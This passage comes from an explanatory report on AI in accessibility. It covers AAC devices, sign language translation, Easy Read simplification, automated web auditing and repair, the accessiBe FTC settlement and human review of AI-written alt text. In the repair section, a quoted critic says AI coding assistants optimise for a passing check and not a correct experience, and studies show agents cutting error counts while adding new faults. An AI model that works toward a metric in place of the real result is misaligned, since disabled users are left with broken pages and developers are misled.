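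That trade-off is reasonable for a joke, which is useless if it arrives late, but would be a bad one for consenting to an operation. An AAC device could let users speak with one click among friends and require a second click in conversations they have marked as important.

The listener can also interfere with the check unintentionally. Weinberg usually shows people his screen as he types, so they read the grey suggestions before he has decided whether to use them. Some took the AI's words for his. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The model's suggestions also mentioned his religious background in unrelated conversations. A private preview would prevent both problems, but it would slow down conversations in which people normally read along.

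### When the words do not come from the user

A device that listens to the other person and generates the reply by itself removes the user's check on what it says. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* by typing one side of a chat and having ChatGPT answer for an imaginary AAC user. ChatGPT replied pleasantly about the rain and a pub crawl, and a listener might have thought it a good conversation, even though nothing in the replies came from a user.

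The researchers compare such a device to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. In blinded tests, the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. The researchers see a similar risk when someone else writes a profile of the user's tastes and the AI uses it to speak for the user.

The comparison is fair for those two designs but much weaker for SpeakFaster, where the user supplies the letters and selects the sentence. Developers could test a doubtful case by giving the user information the model doesn't have. If her messages never convey it, someone or something else is probably writing them.

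Not every AAC user can check AI output the way Weinberg does, since he reads well and has no cognitive impairment. Griffiths and colleagues note that a child who is still learning language may not have a finished thought for the device to express. She may need more time and experience to work out what she thinks. If the device offers her a complete opinion and she selects it, her choice is weak evidence that she holds it. A parent or therapist can notice when a message seems out of character, but can't know what she meant.

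### What 27 AAC users told the AFB

In the AFB survey, 27 AAC users answered questions about their device's voice. Hanuschock and Silverman report the answers as percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

| Question | Best ratings | Middle rating | Worst ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the voice? | 8 very good | 12 OK | 7 bad or very bad |
| How well does it represent you? | 14 somewhat or very well | 7 OK | 6 not at all |
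| Do people understand it? | 22 always or mostly | 3 OK | 2 sometimes or always misunderstood |

A voice can be perfectly clear and still sound nothing like the user. The survey included no questions about errors in AI-written messages, so its results can't show how often these users encountered or caught them.

Nineteen of the 27 users suggested improvements. One wanted the device to predict better from context, and another wanted an AI like Claude to act as an "intellectual advocate" and put complex ideas into accessible language. Some users want more help with wording, so it is important that they can still see and reject the result.

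### Blind people who write with AI

A blind person who drafts an email with AI can usually check it well, because she knows what she wanted to say and her screen reader can read her the whole draft. In the interviews by Dey and colleagues, blind and low-vision participants regarded emails and presentations as low-stakes tasks they could give to AI. One participant used the output only as an outline. In a presentation, though, a blind user can check the words but may not be able to tell that a picture covers half of them.

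She loses that advantage when the same chatbot reads her someone else's letter. Dey and colleagues worry that trust earned on easy tasks will carry over to important ones. They recommend a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, along with spoken warnings when the system fails or has low confidence.

An inaccessible interface can also stop users from checking AI output that they could otherwise check. One participant's screen reader read out the AI's answer, but the participant could not find the text on the screen to copy it.

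### What sign language translation can do in 2026

Some sign language software turns video of a person signing into text, and some turns text into signing by an avatar, which may be an animated figure or a realistic artificial person. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026) review both kinds in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* and find that performance is still limited. Improvements often hold only for a particular dataset, subject or recording setup.

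Signers use their hands, face and body at the same time. In many sign languages, a headshake can make a sentence negative without a separate sign for "not", and raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question. Signs with a fixed dictionary form may make up less than 60% of what people sign. The rest includes pointing and signs that people shape as they go, such as moving a flat hand through the air to show a car parking. Software that matches movements against a fixed list can't reliably translate pointing or signs shaped this way.

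Sign language translation software also has little material to train on. The usual test set contains about 8,000 clips of German television weather forecasts, signed by nine interpreters. Larger collections exist, including 1,467 hours from the BBC, but many consist of interpreted broadcasts. Interpreters working from speech may sign differently from deaf people talking to one another, and the software learns the interpreters' habits.

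An avatar can produce signing that follows the grammar of a spoken language or doesn't consistently belong to any one sign language. A hearing manager who commissions the avatar may be satisfied because it looks like signing to her.

### Fluent text that does not depend on the hands

In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) tested how much translation models rely on the signing by covering parts of the video and running six research models on it. They scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure that counts how many short word sequences match a human translation.

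Three of the models kept 80% to 83% of their score on the weather forecasts when both of the signer's hands were hidden. Hiding the face lowered scores more, leaving the six models with 53% to 68%. Some of the score that remained with the hands hidden may be legitimate, since the face carries grammar and signers often mouth words. But five of the models still scored about 7.3 points on average with both the hands and face hidden, which is nearly three times the gap between the best and worst of the six on the normal video.

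Weather forecasts are repetitive, so a model can write a plausible one without correctly interpreting much of the signing. Common words such as "in" and "the" also raise its BLEU score, though they are easy to guess. The results show that a fluent translation is poor evidence that the software interpreted the signing correctly. They don't give an error rate for any product, since these were research models on a narrow subject.

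### Why neither person may notice a mistranslation

Suppose a surgeon asks a deaf patient whether she took her blood thinner this morning. The patient signs "took" and shakes her head. The software translating her signing into speech misses the headshake and says "I took it this morning". The answer sounds normal to the surgeon and the patient can't hear it, so neither of them knows that the software has reversed her meaning.

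Showing the patient the text would help if she reads English comfortably, but English is a second language for many deaf signers. The other direction is no easier to check. If the surgeon says "Don't take it for two days" and the avatar signs "three", the surgeon can't read the signing to catch the error. The patient can notice clumsy or garbled signing, but she can't detect a wrong number when the signing is clear.

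As with captions, asking her to repeat the answer may only repeat the error. They could catch some errors by writing down the number and the drug's name. A qualified interpreter can understand both people and stop the conversation when something is unclear.

### Which uses deaf and interpreter organisations accept

According to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, deaf and interpreter communities commonly worry that AI will quietly replace human interpreters. The reviewers cite the World Federation of the Deaf, among others, for the widely shared position that projects should aim to provide access when no interpreter is available, without displacing interpreters. The British Deaf Association and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology have also published guidance.

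According to the review, AI signing is acceptable for low-risk uses, such as transport announcements and pre-recorded information videos, if deaf experts verify the quality, but it is not acceptable as a replacement for qualified interpreters in healthcare consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings.

The case for wider use of signing avatars is strongest where nobody would have booked an interpreter. A railway station won't employ one to sign every platform change, so without an avatar there is often no signing. The announcements use few words, and deaf experts can approve the standard sentences in advance. Passengers can also check the avatar against the departure board. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers who work on this technology, argue that careful use could give deaf people more access and more choice.

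In an emergency, imperfect AI translation may be better than none. If a deaf patient arrives at a hospital at night and no interpreter can come for an hour, the software could help staff explain the wait or ask where it hurts, and they could confirm the answer by pointing. But the hospital should also try a video call with an interpreter, and use writing if the patient prefers it. It would be unsafe to rely on the software for a drug history or consent to surgery unless a delay were even more dangerous.

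Once a hospital owns the software, it has less reason to pay for interpreters, and it can start to call them "unavailable" when it just hasn't budgeted for them. The review warns of a two-tier system in which some deaf people get interpreters and others get cheaper tools. Hospitals could guard against this by recording every use of the software and why no interpreter was present. Deaf patients should be able to refuse the software and complain about its errors.

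### How simplified text loses a condition

Plain language is writing that its readers can understand the first time they read it. Easy Read is simpler still, uses short sentences and pictures, and is mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. An AI model can draft either in seconds, but being told to keep sentences short can lead it to remove a condition or warning that should stay.

In an invented example, a benefits office writes, "You can keep your payment if you work less than 16 hours a week and tell us within 14 days." A model might simplify this to "You can keep your payment if you work less than 16 hours a week." The new version is clear and sounds official, but someone who follows it could lose the payment because she didn't know she had to report her job.

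A readability score can make this error look like an improvement. The Flesch reading ease formula gives higher scores to easier text:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The full sentence has 20 words and 24 syllables and scores about 85. The shortened one has 14 words and 16 syllables and scores about 96. The formula counts words and syllables, so the score doesn't reflect the loss of the duty to report. A better edit would keep that duty in its own sentence: "You must tell us about your job within 14 days."

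### How people with intellectual disabilities check Easy Read

Easy Read producers often ask people with intellectual disabilities to review their drafts. The reviewers explain the text in their own words and point out confusing words or pictures. They can catch problems that an expert misses. For example, a reader who sees a picture of a calendar next to "14 days" might think they have to wait until the 14th.

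But a reviewer who explains the shortened sentence correctly will repeat its mistake, because the sentence itself is wrong. She could catch the omission if she receives the payment herself and knows the rule, but the office can't count on that. So somebody who knows the rules has to compare the draft with the original.

Ranum and colleagues' alternative to BLEU suggests a way to combine the two checks. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from a correct translation, covering details such as quantities, times and negation. It then tried to answer them using only the translation under test, with "not stated" as an option. An Easy Read producer could do the same with human reviewers. A benefits officer would write questions from the original, such as "Sam gets a job for 10 hours a week. Does he have to tell anyone?" If the reviewers can't answer from the simplified text, something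 important is missing or unclear.

An average score would not be enough. When Ranum and colleagues tested their method on pairs of English sentences with similar words but different meanings, the wrong sentences still scored 55.7%, because most of the questions had the same answer. A benefits office should therefore require a correct answer to every question about a deadline, a dose or a warning. It should also repeat the expert check after the reviewers make changes, because clearer wording can introduce new errors.

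The table shows who can detect a wrong meaning in each case, and what the others can judge.

| AI output | Who can detect a wrong meaning | What others can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from an AAC device | The user, if she can read it before the device speaks | The listener can judge whether it sounds natural |
| Email drafted for a blind writer | The writer, using her screen reader | The recipient can judge the style |
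| Live sign language translation | An interpreter, or a participant who can follow both the original and the translation | A deaf person can judge the avatar's signing, and a hearing person can judge the English |
| Pre-recorded signed announcement | A deaf expert who has the original text | A hearing manager can judge the avatar's appearance |
| Easy Read text | A subject expert who has the original | Readers with intellectual disabilities can judge whether it is clear |

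## How much of a website's accessibility can software test and repair alone?

Software alone can find about a quarter to just over half of a website's accessibility problems, depending on the counting method. It can also fix some of them, but the language models tested in 2026 left some unfixed and sometimes added new ones. A web team can usually check the result itself, unlike a blind person who is given a description of a photo.

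### Contrast, alt text and focus order

Software can check colour contrast by calculation. WCAG requires a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background:

contrast ratio = (luminance of lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (luminance of darker colour + 0.05)

Luminance measures brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mid-grey text with a luminance of 0.1845 on a white page has a contrast ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or 4.48, so it fails. A slightly darker grey reaches 4.54 and passes. A scanner can detect this difference, though few people could see it. Text over a photograph is harder for a scanner to check because the background changes from one letter to the next.

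Software can detect missing alt text and recognise some useless alt text. In February 2025, WebAIM (2025), a non-profit at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of the top million websites and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as "graphic" or a file name.

A scanner can't check whether a sensible-looking description suits the page. Suppose a clothes shop describes a photo of a red coat as "woman smiling". The description is true and passes the scan, but it doesn't help a blind customer choose a coat. On a dentist's website the same words might be fine. Developers can also leave the alt text empty so that screen readers skip a decorative image, but a scanner can't confirm that the image is decorative.

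Focus order is the order in which a keyboard user reaches links, buttons and form fields by pressing Tab. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* gives the example of a search page with a filter panel. The code can show that the search box has a label, but someone has to open the filter and press the keys to find out whether opening it moves the user into the panel and whether she can get back to the results afterwards.

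In the same study, AI agents that operated the pages themselves detected nine of ten keyboard failures that two other automated methods had missed. In these failures, keyboard users couldn't operate a control or couldn't move away from it, which is a clearer problem than an order that works but makes no sense.

### False alarms and missed problems

A false positive is a problem that a scanner reports but that isn't there. A false negative is a real problem that it misses. Researchers usually summarise the two with these measures:

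precision = real problems reported ÷ all problems reported

recall = real problems reported ÷ all real problems

A scanner with high precision gives an auditor few false alarms to check, and one with high recall leaves her fewer problems to find herself. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* measured precision and recall against expert audits of 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms. Each of its 250 records paired one page with one WCAG requirement, and the experts had reported a failure in 78 of them.

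The study compared axe-core, a widely used scanner that applies fixed rules, with two methods based on AI models. In one, a model judged the page from a screenshot and a structured summary, without interacting with it. In the other, a separate agent for each requirement could also click, type and take measurements. The table gives the published recall and precision, with approximate counts calculated from them.

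| Method | Failures found (of 78) | Recall | Precision | Reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 36% | 90% | 31 |
| Model without interaction | 52 | 67% | 61% | 85 |
| AI agents | 67 | 86% | 56% | 120 |

The agents found 39 more failures than axe-core, but an auditor would have to check about 89 more reports. If each report took five minutes, checking them would take over seven hours, or about 11 minutes per additional failure. That would be worthwhile for a benefits application, but perhaps not for an old press release.

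The agents' real precision may be higher than 56%. The researchers assumed that a page met a requirement if the experts hadn't listed a failure, but experts don't record everything, so some of the supposed false alarms could be real problems. The 78 failures also covered only 15 requirements, although the researchers had built agents for 40, so the recall figure doesn't cover the rest.

### Why published coverage figures differ

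WebAIM (2020) estimated that software can detect 25% to 35% of possible WCAG failures. In a UK government comparison cited by HTTP Archive, every scanner found less than half of the errors. Gullo (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that the best scanner in one benchmark found about 40%. Deque, which develops axe-core and sells accessibility testing, has claimed a higher figure, 57%, based on the issues in its customers' audits.

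The vendor has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, but much of the gap could come from whether people count requirements or individual issues. Suppose a site breaks ten WCAG requirements, and a scanner can detect failures of three of them: contrast, missing alt text and missing form labels. Its coverage by requirement is 30%. If the site has 100 individual issues and 60 of them involve those three requirements, its coverage by issue could be 60%.

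Faults that software can detect by calculation also tend to repeat. A designer's choice of pale grey text can produce dozens of errors on a page. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, low-contrast text made up 29.6 of the 51 errors detected on an average home page, or 58%. Counting each issue separately therefore gives a scanner a lot of credit for finding the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

Neither percentage measures how much harm a fault does. If a checkout traps keyboard users in the postcode field, that one fault might be 1% of the site's total, but it stops them from buying anything. A team that wants to know whether people can use its site should check which tasks they can complete, because a coverage figure doesn't measure that.

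The total also depends on the auditors. If they miss problems, the scanner appears to have found a larger share than it really did.

### How well language models audit pages

*InterA11y* (2026) compared several checkers on a test set weighted towards difficult cases, many of which depend on what happens when someone uses the page. The best combination of rule-based checkers found 33.5% of the errors, and 30.3% of its reports were false. Three checkers based on language models each found about 30% to 50% of the errors, more than any single rule-based checker. The checkers would probably find a larger share on ordinary pages, where more of the errors are simple.

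Changing the model inside one checker altered the share of false reports by up to 26.5 percentage points, and the best model in one checker could be the worst in another. A newer model may not improve a checker, so teams should test each new version on pages whose faults they already know.

When the model in *InterA11y* missed an error, it was usually because its instructions didn't cover the problem or because it lacked the necessary evidence. Many false alarms also came from incomplete evidence or from misreading the rules. Better instructions and more information about the page might therefore help as much as a stronger model.

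Letting a model operate the page provides more evidence, but the model can make mistakes. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) had an AI agent carry out tasks on 31 websites and report navigation failures. Reviewers confirmed 158 of its 276 reports, a precision of 57.2%. The agent reached its step limit in 306 of 516 task attempts and made at least one recorded action error in 367. An agent that gets stuck may wrongly report a fault in the page.

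The researchers' own tool did better by exploring the sites at random and checking them against fixed properties that navigation should have. Reviewers confirmed 274 of its 309 reports (88.7%). But precision doesn't measure how many failures either method missed, and a tool that relies on fixed properties can't detect failures that those properties don't cover.

### Websites that AI agents build

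*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of AI-written websites. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it in ordinary language, often without reading the code. The researchers had coding agents build 90 versions of three websites: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max in three coding tools, with different amounts of reasoning.

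None of the 90 websites was fully accessible. On average, 80 elements per site violated at least one WCAG requirement, and every site had text with too little contrast. Yet 80 of the 90 got a perfect score for doing what the prompt asked. A developer who only tried the features with a mouse would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The agents' records help explain this. In nearly half of the runs whose reasoning the researchers could read, the agent mentioned accessibility, but no agent ran a check for it. A model may have learned the right rules and still not test whether its page follows them.

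Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites using Skills, files of instructions an agent can consult for a particular kind of task. A general accessibility Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.06 to 92.13. A Skill with contrast-checking scripts raised it to 92.56 and cut contrast violations from 12.5% to 4.0%. No site became fully accessible. With the general Skill, the score for working features also fell by an average of 19 points. Screen reader users might have more trouble with a labelled button that does nothing than with an unlabelled one that works.

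The researchers evaluated the sites by running three automatic checkers while a script moved through the pages. This was better than scanning only the first page, since some faults appear only after a user opens a menu or fills in a form. But the checkers still couldn't judge most questions of meaning. A small test with blind users supported the findings, but it was too limited to show what the checkers had missed across all 90 sites.

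Huq and colleagues' average of 80 violations comes from three checkers run over several pages, while WebAIM's 50 to 60 errors per home page come from one scanner. The higher figure also doesn't mean, then, that AI-built sites are worse than the home pages WebAIM scans. Huq and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did.

### Repairs that add new faults

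Repairing a site seems easier than building one, because the model starts with a list of faults. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) had an AI agent rewrite pages and compared the violations before and after. The total fell on representative pages, but many violations remained and some types became more common.

The faults the agent introduced mostly involved ARIA, a set of code attributes that tell screen readers what a custom control is and what state it is in. The agent used attributes that the element didn't support, repeated information already in the HTML, and added empty labels. It also changed the structure of some pages. Repeated information may do little harm, but a change in structure can affect how a screen reader user moves through the whole page.

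A net drop in errors can hide new errors that the agent introduced. If a page goes from 50 errors to 20, the agent may have fixed 30, or it may have fixed 40 and introduced 10. Studies should report how many errors the agent fixed and how many it introduced, because a team that knows about the old errors may not look for new ones.

Giving a model more of the accessibility standard, WCAG, doesn't necessarily improve its repairs. *A11YRepair* (2026) counts 86 requirements in WCAG and 595 techniques for meeting them, and reports that retrieving this material indiscriminately wasted space in the prompt and distracted the model. Its system instead groups related violations in the same part of the code and repairs them together, which should reduce the risk that one repair undoes another.

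It is still hard to say which method works best. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the research, found that studies mostly covered narrow tasks and had few benchmarks in common. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that several earlier correction studies didn't address faults of meaning or compare the model's repairs with human ones.

Scanners are also unreliable for checking whether a repair conveys the right meaning. Adding the alt text "image" removes the error for missing alt text without helping anyone. News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of AI coding assistants from the chief product officer of Level Access, which sells accessibility testing: "they optimize for a passing check, not a correct experience."

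### Did AI-written code make the web worse in 2026?

WebAIM's February 2026 scan detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of a million home pages, up from 94.8% in 2025, according to a passage from its report reproduced in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026). WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1.

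A different scanner, axe-core, gave a similar result on online shops. Davies (2026) ran it on 59,400 product pages in July and August for *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* and found failures on 95.98% of them. On 64%, at least one failure had axe-core's highest impact rating.

Gullo argues that AI coding tools are making the web worse by producing more pages with the same defects and no knowledgeable person checking them. WebAIM more cautiously says, in a passage quoted by News Wire, that the trends "likely reflect" several changes, including greater use of third-party frameworks and AI-assisted coding.

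The scan can't settle the question because it doesn't record who or what wrote the pages. The results from earlier years are also a reason for caution. The table combines WebAIM's figures with the yearly percentages that Ott collected in *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026). The 2026 element count comes from accessiBe's *95 Percent of Websites Still Fail Basic WCAG Standards* (2026), which repeats WebAIM's results. The last column is calculated.

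| February scan | Pages with failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 47.6 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 48.4 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 40.6 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 39.0 |

On these measures, the web was about as accessible in 2026 as in 2024. Errors per page rose by 10% in 2026, less than the 13.6% rise between 2023 and 2024, when coding agents were far less capable. Ott suggests that a statistician would treat the latest change in the percentage as normal variation. The change of 1.1 points is too large to be sampling error, because it represents about 11,000 of a million pages. But changes in the list of top sites or in the scanner could move the figure from year to year, and 2025 may have been an unusually good year.

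The growth in page size is large enough to account for the whole rise in errors. The average page had 14% more elements than in 2025 and 10% more errors, so errors per element fell slightly. This shows that pages were not built more carelessly per element, but WebAIM warns against using the ratio to judge accessibility, because extra layout code lowers it without removing any barriers. AI tools may be one reason for the extra code, though pages were growing every year before these tools became common.

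Two changes in particular errors only weakly support the AI explanation, since human developers could have caused both. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of home pages with low-contrast text rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, and low contrast was also the most common fault in the sites built for Huq and colleagues. The share with missing alt text fell from 55.5% to 53.1%, which could mean that AI tools are filling it in, well or badly.

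ARIA use grew by 27% in the year to 2026, and pages with ARIA had an average of 59.1 errors, compared with 42 for pages without it. The attributes didn't necessarily cause the extra errors, since WebAIM notes that pages with ARIA are more complex. ARIA use also grew by 18.5% in the year to 2025, when errors fell.

AI has probably contributed to the rise, mainly by helping people publish faster than they test. In the Level Access survey of 2,530 digital professionals reported by News Wire, 51% of those using AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up quality assurance and testing. The survey is vendor research based on opinions, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. A better test would compare new pages of similar size and purpose built with and without AI, and record how much human testing each received.

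### The accessiBe case

accessiBe sells an overlay called accessWidget. The company advertised that it could make any website compliant with WCAG. One advertisement called it "The #1 Web Accessibility Solution for WCAG & ADA Compliance", referring to the Americans with Disabilities Act.

In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against accessiBe and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that accessWidget didn't make all of its users' websites compliant, so accessiBe's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that accessiBe had made articles and reviews on other websites look like independent opinions and hadn't disclosed its connections to the reviewers. The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the proposed order and invited public comments.

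Several commenters wanted the FTC to go further, and one asked for a larger payment. In letters dated 21 April 2025, the agency replied that the order gave comprehensive relief overall and that it would adopt the order unchanged (FTC, 2025). The National Federation of the Blind was among the organisations that supported the action.

The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. The agency may use the money to refund consumers, presumably the businesses that bought the widget rather than the disabled people who visited their sites. accessiBe must disclose its connections with people who endorse its products and may not misrepresent what those products do. Before customers commit to paying, it must tell them about certain limits on which domains the product covers. Once the order became final, each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

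Under the order, accessiBe may still sell accessWidget. It may also claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, if it has evidence for the claim. The FTC's letters describe the standard as "competent and reliable evidence". A clean scan could hardly meet that standard, because a scan leaves much of WCAG untested. The company would presumably need expert audits of many different websites running the widget, repeated over time to support a claim of continued compliance.

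The payment, which Gullo calls a fine, was part of a settlement, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. accessiBe has since defended the broader case for its business in a July 2026 article labeled as paid for by the company. accessiBe argues that faults are accumulating faster than the industry's existing methods can handle, that the common errors persist because nobody checked for them, and that most need only a line or two of code to fix.

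### Arguments for and against overlays

accessiBe is right that many common errors are simple. An overlay can correct some computable faults, such as a missing page language or text that is too pale, across a whole site within minutes. A small shop that rents its website from a large platform may be unable to edit the code and may not be able to afford a consultant. Some overlays also let visitors enlarge text or change colours, which can help people who don't know that their browser or phone already has similar settings.

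But an overlay can only repair a fault correctly if it detects the fault and works out the correct content or behavior. If a scanner detects 36% of failures, as axe-core did in the expert comparison, and the overlay repairs 80% of those correctly, the overlay fixes about 29% of all failures. The 80% is an assumption, and an overlay that uses AI might detect more than 36%. Even with perfect repairs, it couldn't fix more than it detects, so a promise of full compliance is realistic only if the overlay detects almost every failure.

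The script also changes the page after it has loaded, and those changes may conflict with a screen reader or with the site's next redesign. According to the FTC's summary, one company that commented on the accessiBe order warned that an accessibility product may increase barriers and that relying on an ineffective one delays better solutions. The delay can happen even when the script does no damage, because a manager who thinks the site is compliant has no reason to pay for repairs.

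Critics also argue that overlays don't protect companies in court. Gullo cites a settlement between the LightHouse, an organisation for blind people, and the payroll company ADP, under which overlays "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility". He adds that about a quarter of US digital accessibility lawsuits in 2024 targeted sites with an overlay. AudioEye's *AI search has moved the digital front door* (2026) reports that 38% of sued companies already had a widget, although AudioEye sells competing services.

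Those percentages show that an overlay doesn't prevent lawsuits, but they can't show whether overlays attract lawsuits without data on how many similar companies use them. If 38% of comparable companies had overlays, a 38% share among the companies sued would suggest that overlays neither raise nor lower the risk of being sued.

In a WebAIM survey of screen reader users, cited in Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026), 84% of respondents thought that more accessible websites would make a bigger difference than better assistive technology. An overlay might be a reasonable stopgap for a known fault if disabled users have tested it and can switch it off, but it is a poor reason to postpone fixing the code.

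### A workable order of checks

A team should start with a scanner because it is cheap and can cover every page. The team should scan each page when it first loads and again after opening its menus and dialogs. Errors that repeat across the site often come from a shared template, so fixing low-contrast text in one footer may remove thousands of them. A language model can then look for problems that the scanner's fixed rules miss, if somebody has time to check its reports.

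Next, an expert should use the site with a keyboard and a screen reader. She usually can't test every page, so she needs a sample. Groves (2026), in *How many pages is enough in an accessibility audit?*, recommends one that represents the differences within the site, including its essential functions, templates, authors and components such as date pickers. For a site built partly with AI, the sample should include pages made with each tool the team used. It should also go well beyond the home page. In AudioEye's scan of 166,457 pages, inner pages averaged 10% more issues, though this is again a vendor's figure.

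The expert should complete whole tasks, such as finding a product, entering an address and correcting a rejected card number. She can judge along the way whether the alt text is useful, the focus order makes sense and the screen reader announces the error message. Her conclusions apply only to the sampled pages, so the team shouldn't present them as proof that every page meets WCAG.

Disabled testers should try the site after the team has fixed what the scanner and the expert found. Otherwise they may spend a paid session finding basic faults, such as a button with no name. The team should give them goals rather than a list of requirements, and include people who use different technologies, such as screen readers, magnification and voice control. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* cites earlier research in which blind users met problems that the guidelines didn't cover. A tester might understand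 every label on a booking form but be unable to tell whether she has booked the ticket.

After any change, the team should rerun the scanner and manually repeat the tasks that the change could affect. If an AI agent made the repair, someone should check that the site's features still work, because the general accessibility Skill that Huq and colleagues tested improved the accessibility score but broke parts of the sites. Small text edits may need only a scan and a quick read. For a new checkout, menu or template, the team should repeat the keyboard and screen reader tests. It should bring back disabled testers when the way people complete a task has changed.

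## Does human review catch errors in AI-written descriptions and documents before publication?

Human review catches some errors in AI drafts, but reviewers also miss many that they could have found by checking the original. The clearest data on detection rates come from medicine, where the rates vary widely, so a publisher can't assume its own editors would perform similarly.

### From draft to published file

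A publisher or university usually has an AI model draft alt text for each image. An editor compares the drafts with the images, corrects the text and publishes the file. In PDF conversion, software adds tags, which are hidden labels that mark headings and table cells and set the reading order for screen readers. A person then checks the tags and fixes any errors.

*Recipe for Success*, from the DAISY Consortium, an international group that works on accessible publishing, applies this process to a bread cookbook. Every image except the cover had the alt text "Image". Gemini 2.0 Flash described the book's 317 images in 20 minutes for 14 cents. The writer then checked a table of thumbnails and descriptions for anything missing or unsuitable. If a careful check took one minute per image, the review would take more than five hours, so almost all the cost would be the editor's time.

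An editor who skips this step may get no warning. BCcampus' *Missing Alt Text*, a guide for teachers in British Columbia, points out that any text in the alt text field passes the Check Accessibility tool, even random characters.

### One photograph on three pages

Suppose an AI model drafts the description "A woman rides a blue bicycle around a corner" for a photograph. The description is accurate, and three publishers use the photograph.

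| Page | What the reader needs | Suitable alt text |
|---|---|---|
| News report on a car-free day | Who she is and what she is doing | Mayor Ana Ruiz cycles to work |
| Shop selling the bicycle | What the bicycle looks like | Blue bicycle with a low frame, front basket and rear rack |
| Physics textbook chapter on turning | Which way she leans | A cyclist leans left as she turns left |

An editor who only checks whether the draft is true would approve it on all three pages, even though it gives none of the readers what they need. The surrounding text matters too. *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (2025) includes fit with the document among its criteria for alt text and penalises repetition of nearby text. If the news caption already names the mayor, the alt text shouldn't name her again.

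CSUN, a public university in California, tells its instructors that the person who chose a picture knows why it is there, and asks them to adjust AI drafts to fit their courses. For the chart in CSUN's article, Microsoft Word suggested "A graph of multiple colored vertical lines", which gives a student no information about the data.

Giving the model context helps a little. When DAISY's software added the paragraphs around each cookbook image to the prompt, "dough balls" became "hamburger buns" in one description, but in most cases the effect wasn't obvious. Changing the style of the prompt had a much larger effect. The writer found the first descriptions of food accurate but flat, so he asked for "warm, indulgent, and inviting language". The model then described a QR code as "a delectable digital morsel". He solved this by sorting the images into types and writing a separate prompt for each.

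His prompt for step-by-step photos included a sample description of three steps. The first three steps in the description he shows as the result match that sample word for word. The sample may have come from the same picture, but an editor should check that the model hasn't copied it into descriptions of other pictures.

### Errors in DAISY's test images

The DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested* reports a separate, informal test of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on pictures from an open science textbook, without any surrounding text. All three models wrote well but made mistakes. One draft placed a plant in a garden that the picture didn't show, and another described a background wall as wooden boxes.

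Two of Gemini's descriptions of the same toad disagreed about whether the light came from the left or the right, which hardly matters in a biology book. The shortest draft, "A green toad sits on a concrete surface", sounds unobjectionable but may be worse for a student. The textbook's own alt text describes a light-coloured toad covered in bright green spots, and the draft doesn't mention the spots.

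Asking the same service again mostly changed only the wording. DAISY recommends a human check before publication, but the test doesn't measure how often such a check catches errors.

### How much editing improves a draft

In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, 12 staff described figures from research papers on human–computer interaction (HCI), a subject most of them knew little about. In mid-2025, they worked first without AI and then with GPT-4o. Eleven HCI experts rated 24 of the descriptions, 12 written with AI and 12 without, and were not told which were AI-assisted. The experts gave the AI-assisted descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy and the unaided ones 3.73.

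The staff were also much faster with AI. All of them finished four figures within 20 minutes, whereas without it they used the full 50 minutes and two still didn't finish. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the AI session always came second.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4o helped staff describe unfamiliar figures, but weak evidence that staff improved GPT-4o's drafts. The experts never rated a description that GPT-4o had written alone. Staff asked the model to improve a draft in fewer than 10% of their requests, and much of their manual editing consisted of turning lists into paragraphs. In one published example, staff missed errors in the description of a figure that showed classroom layouts with yellow dots for small devices. The AI-assisted description put the dots at the centre of each group of desks, but an expert noticed that some were at the end and that some groups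 had more than one.

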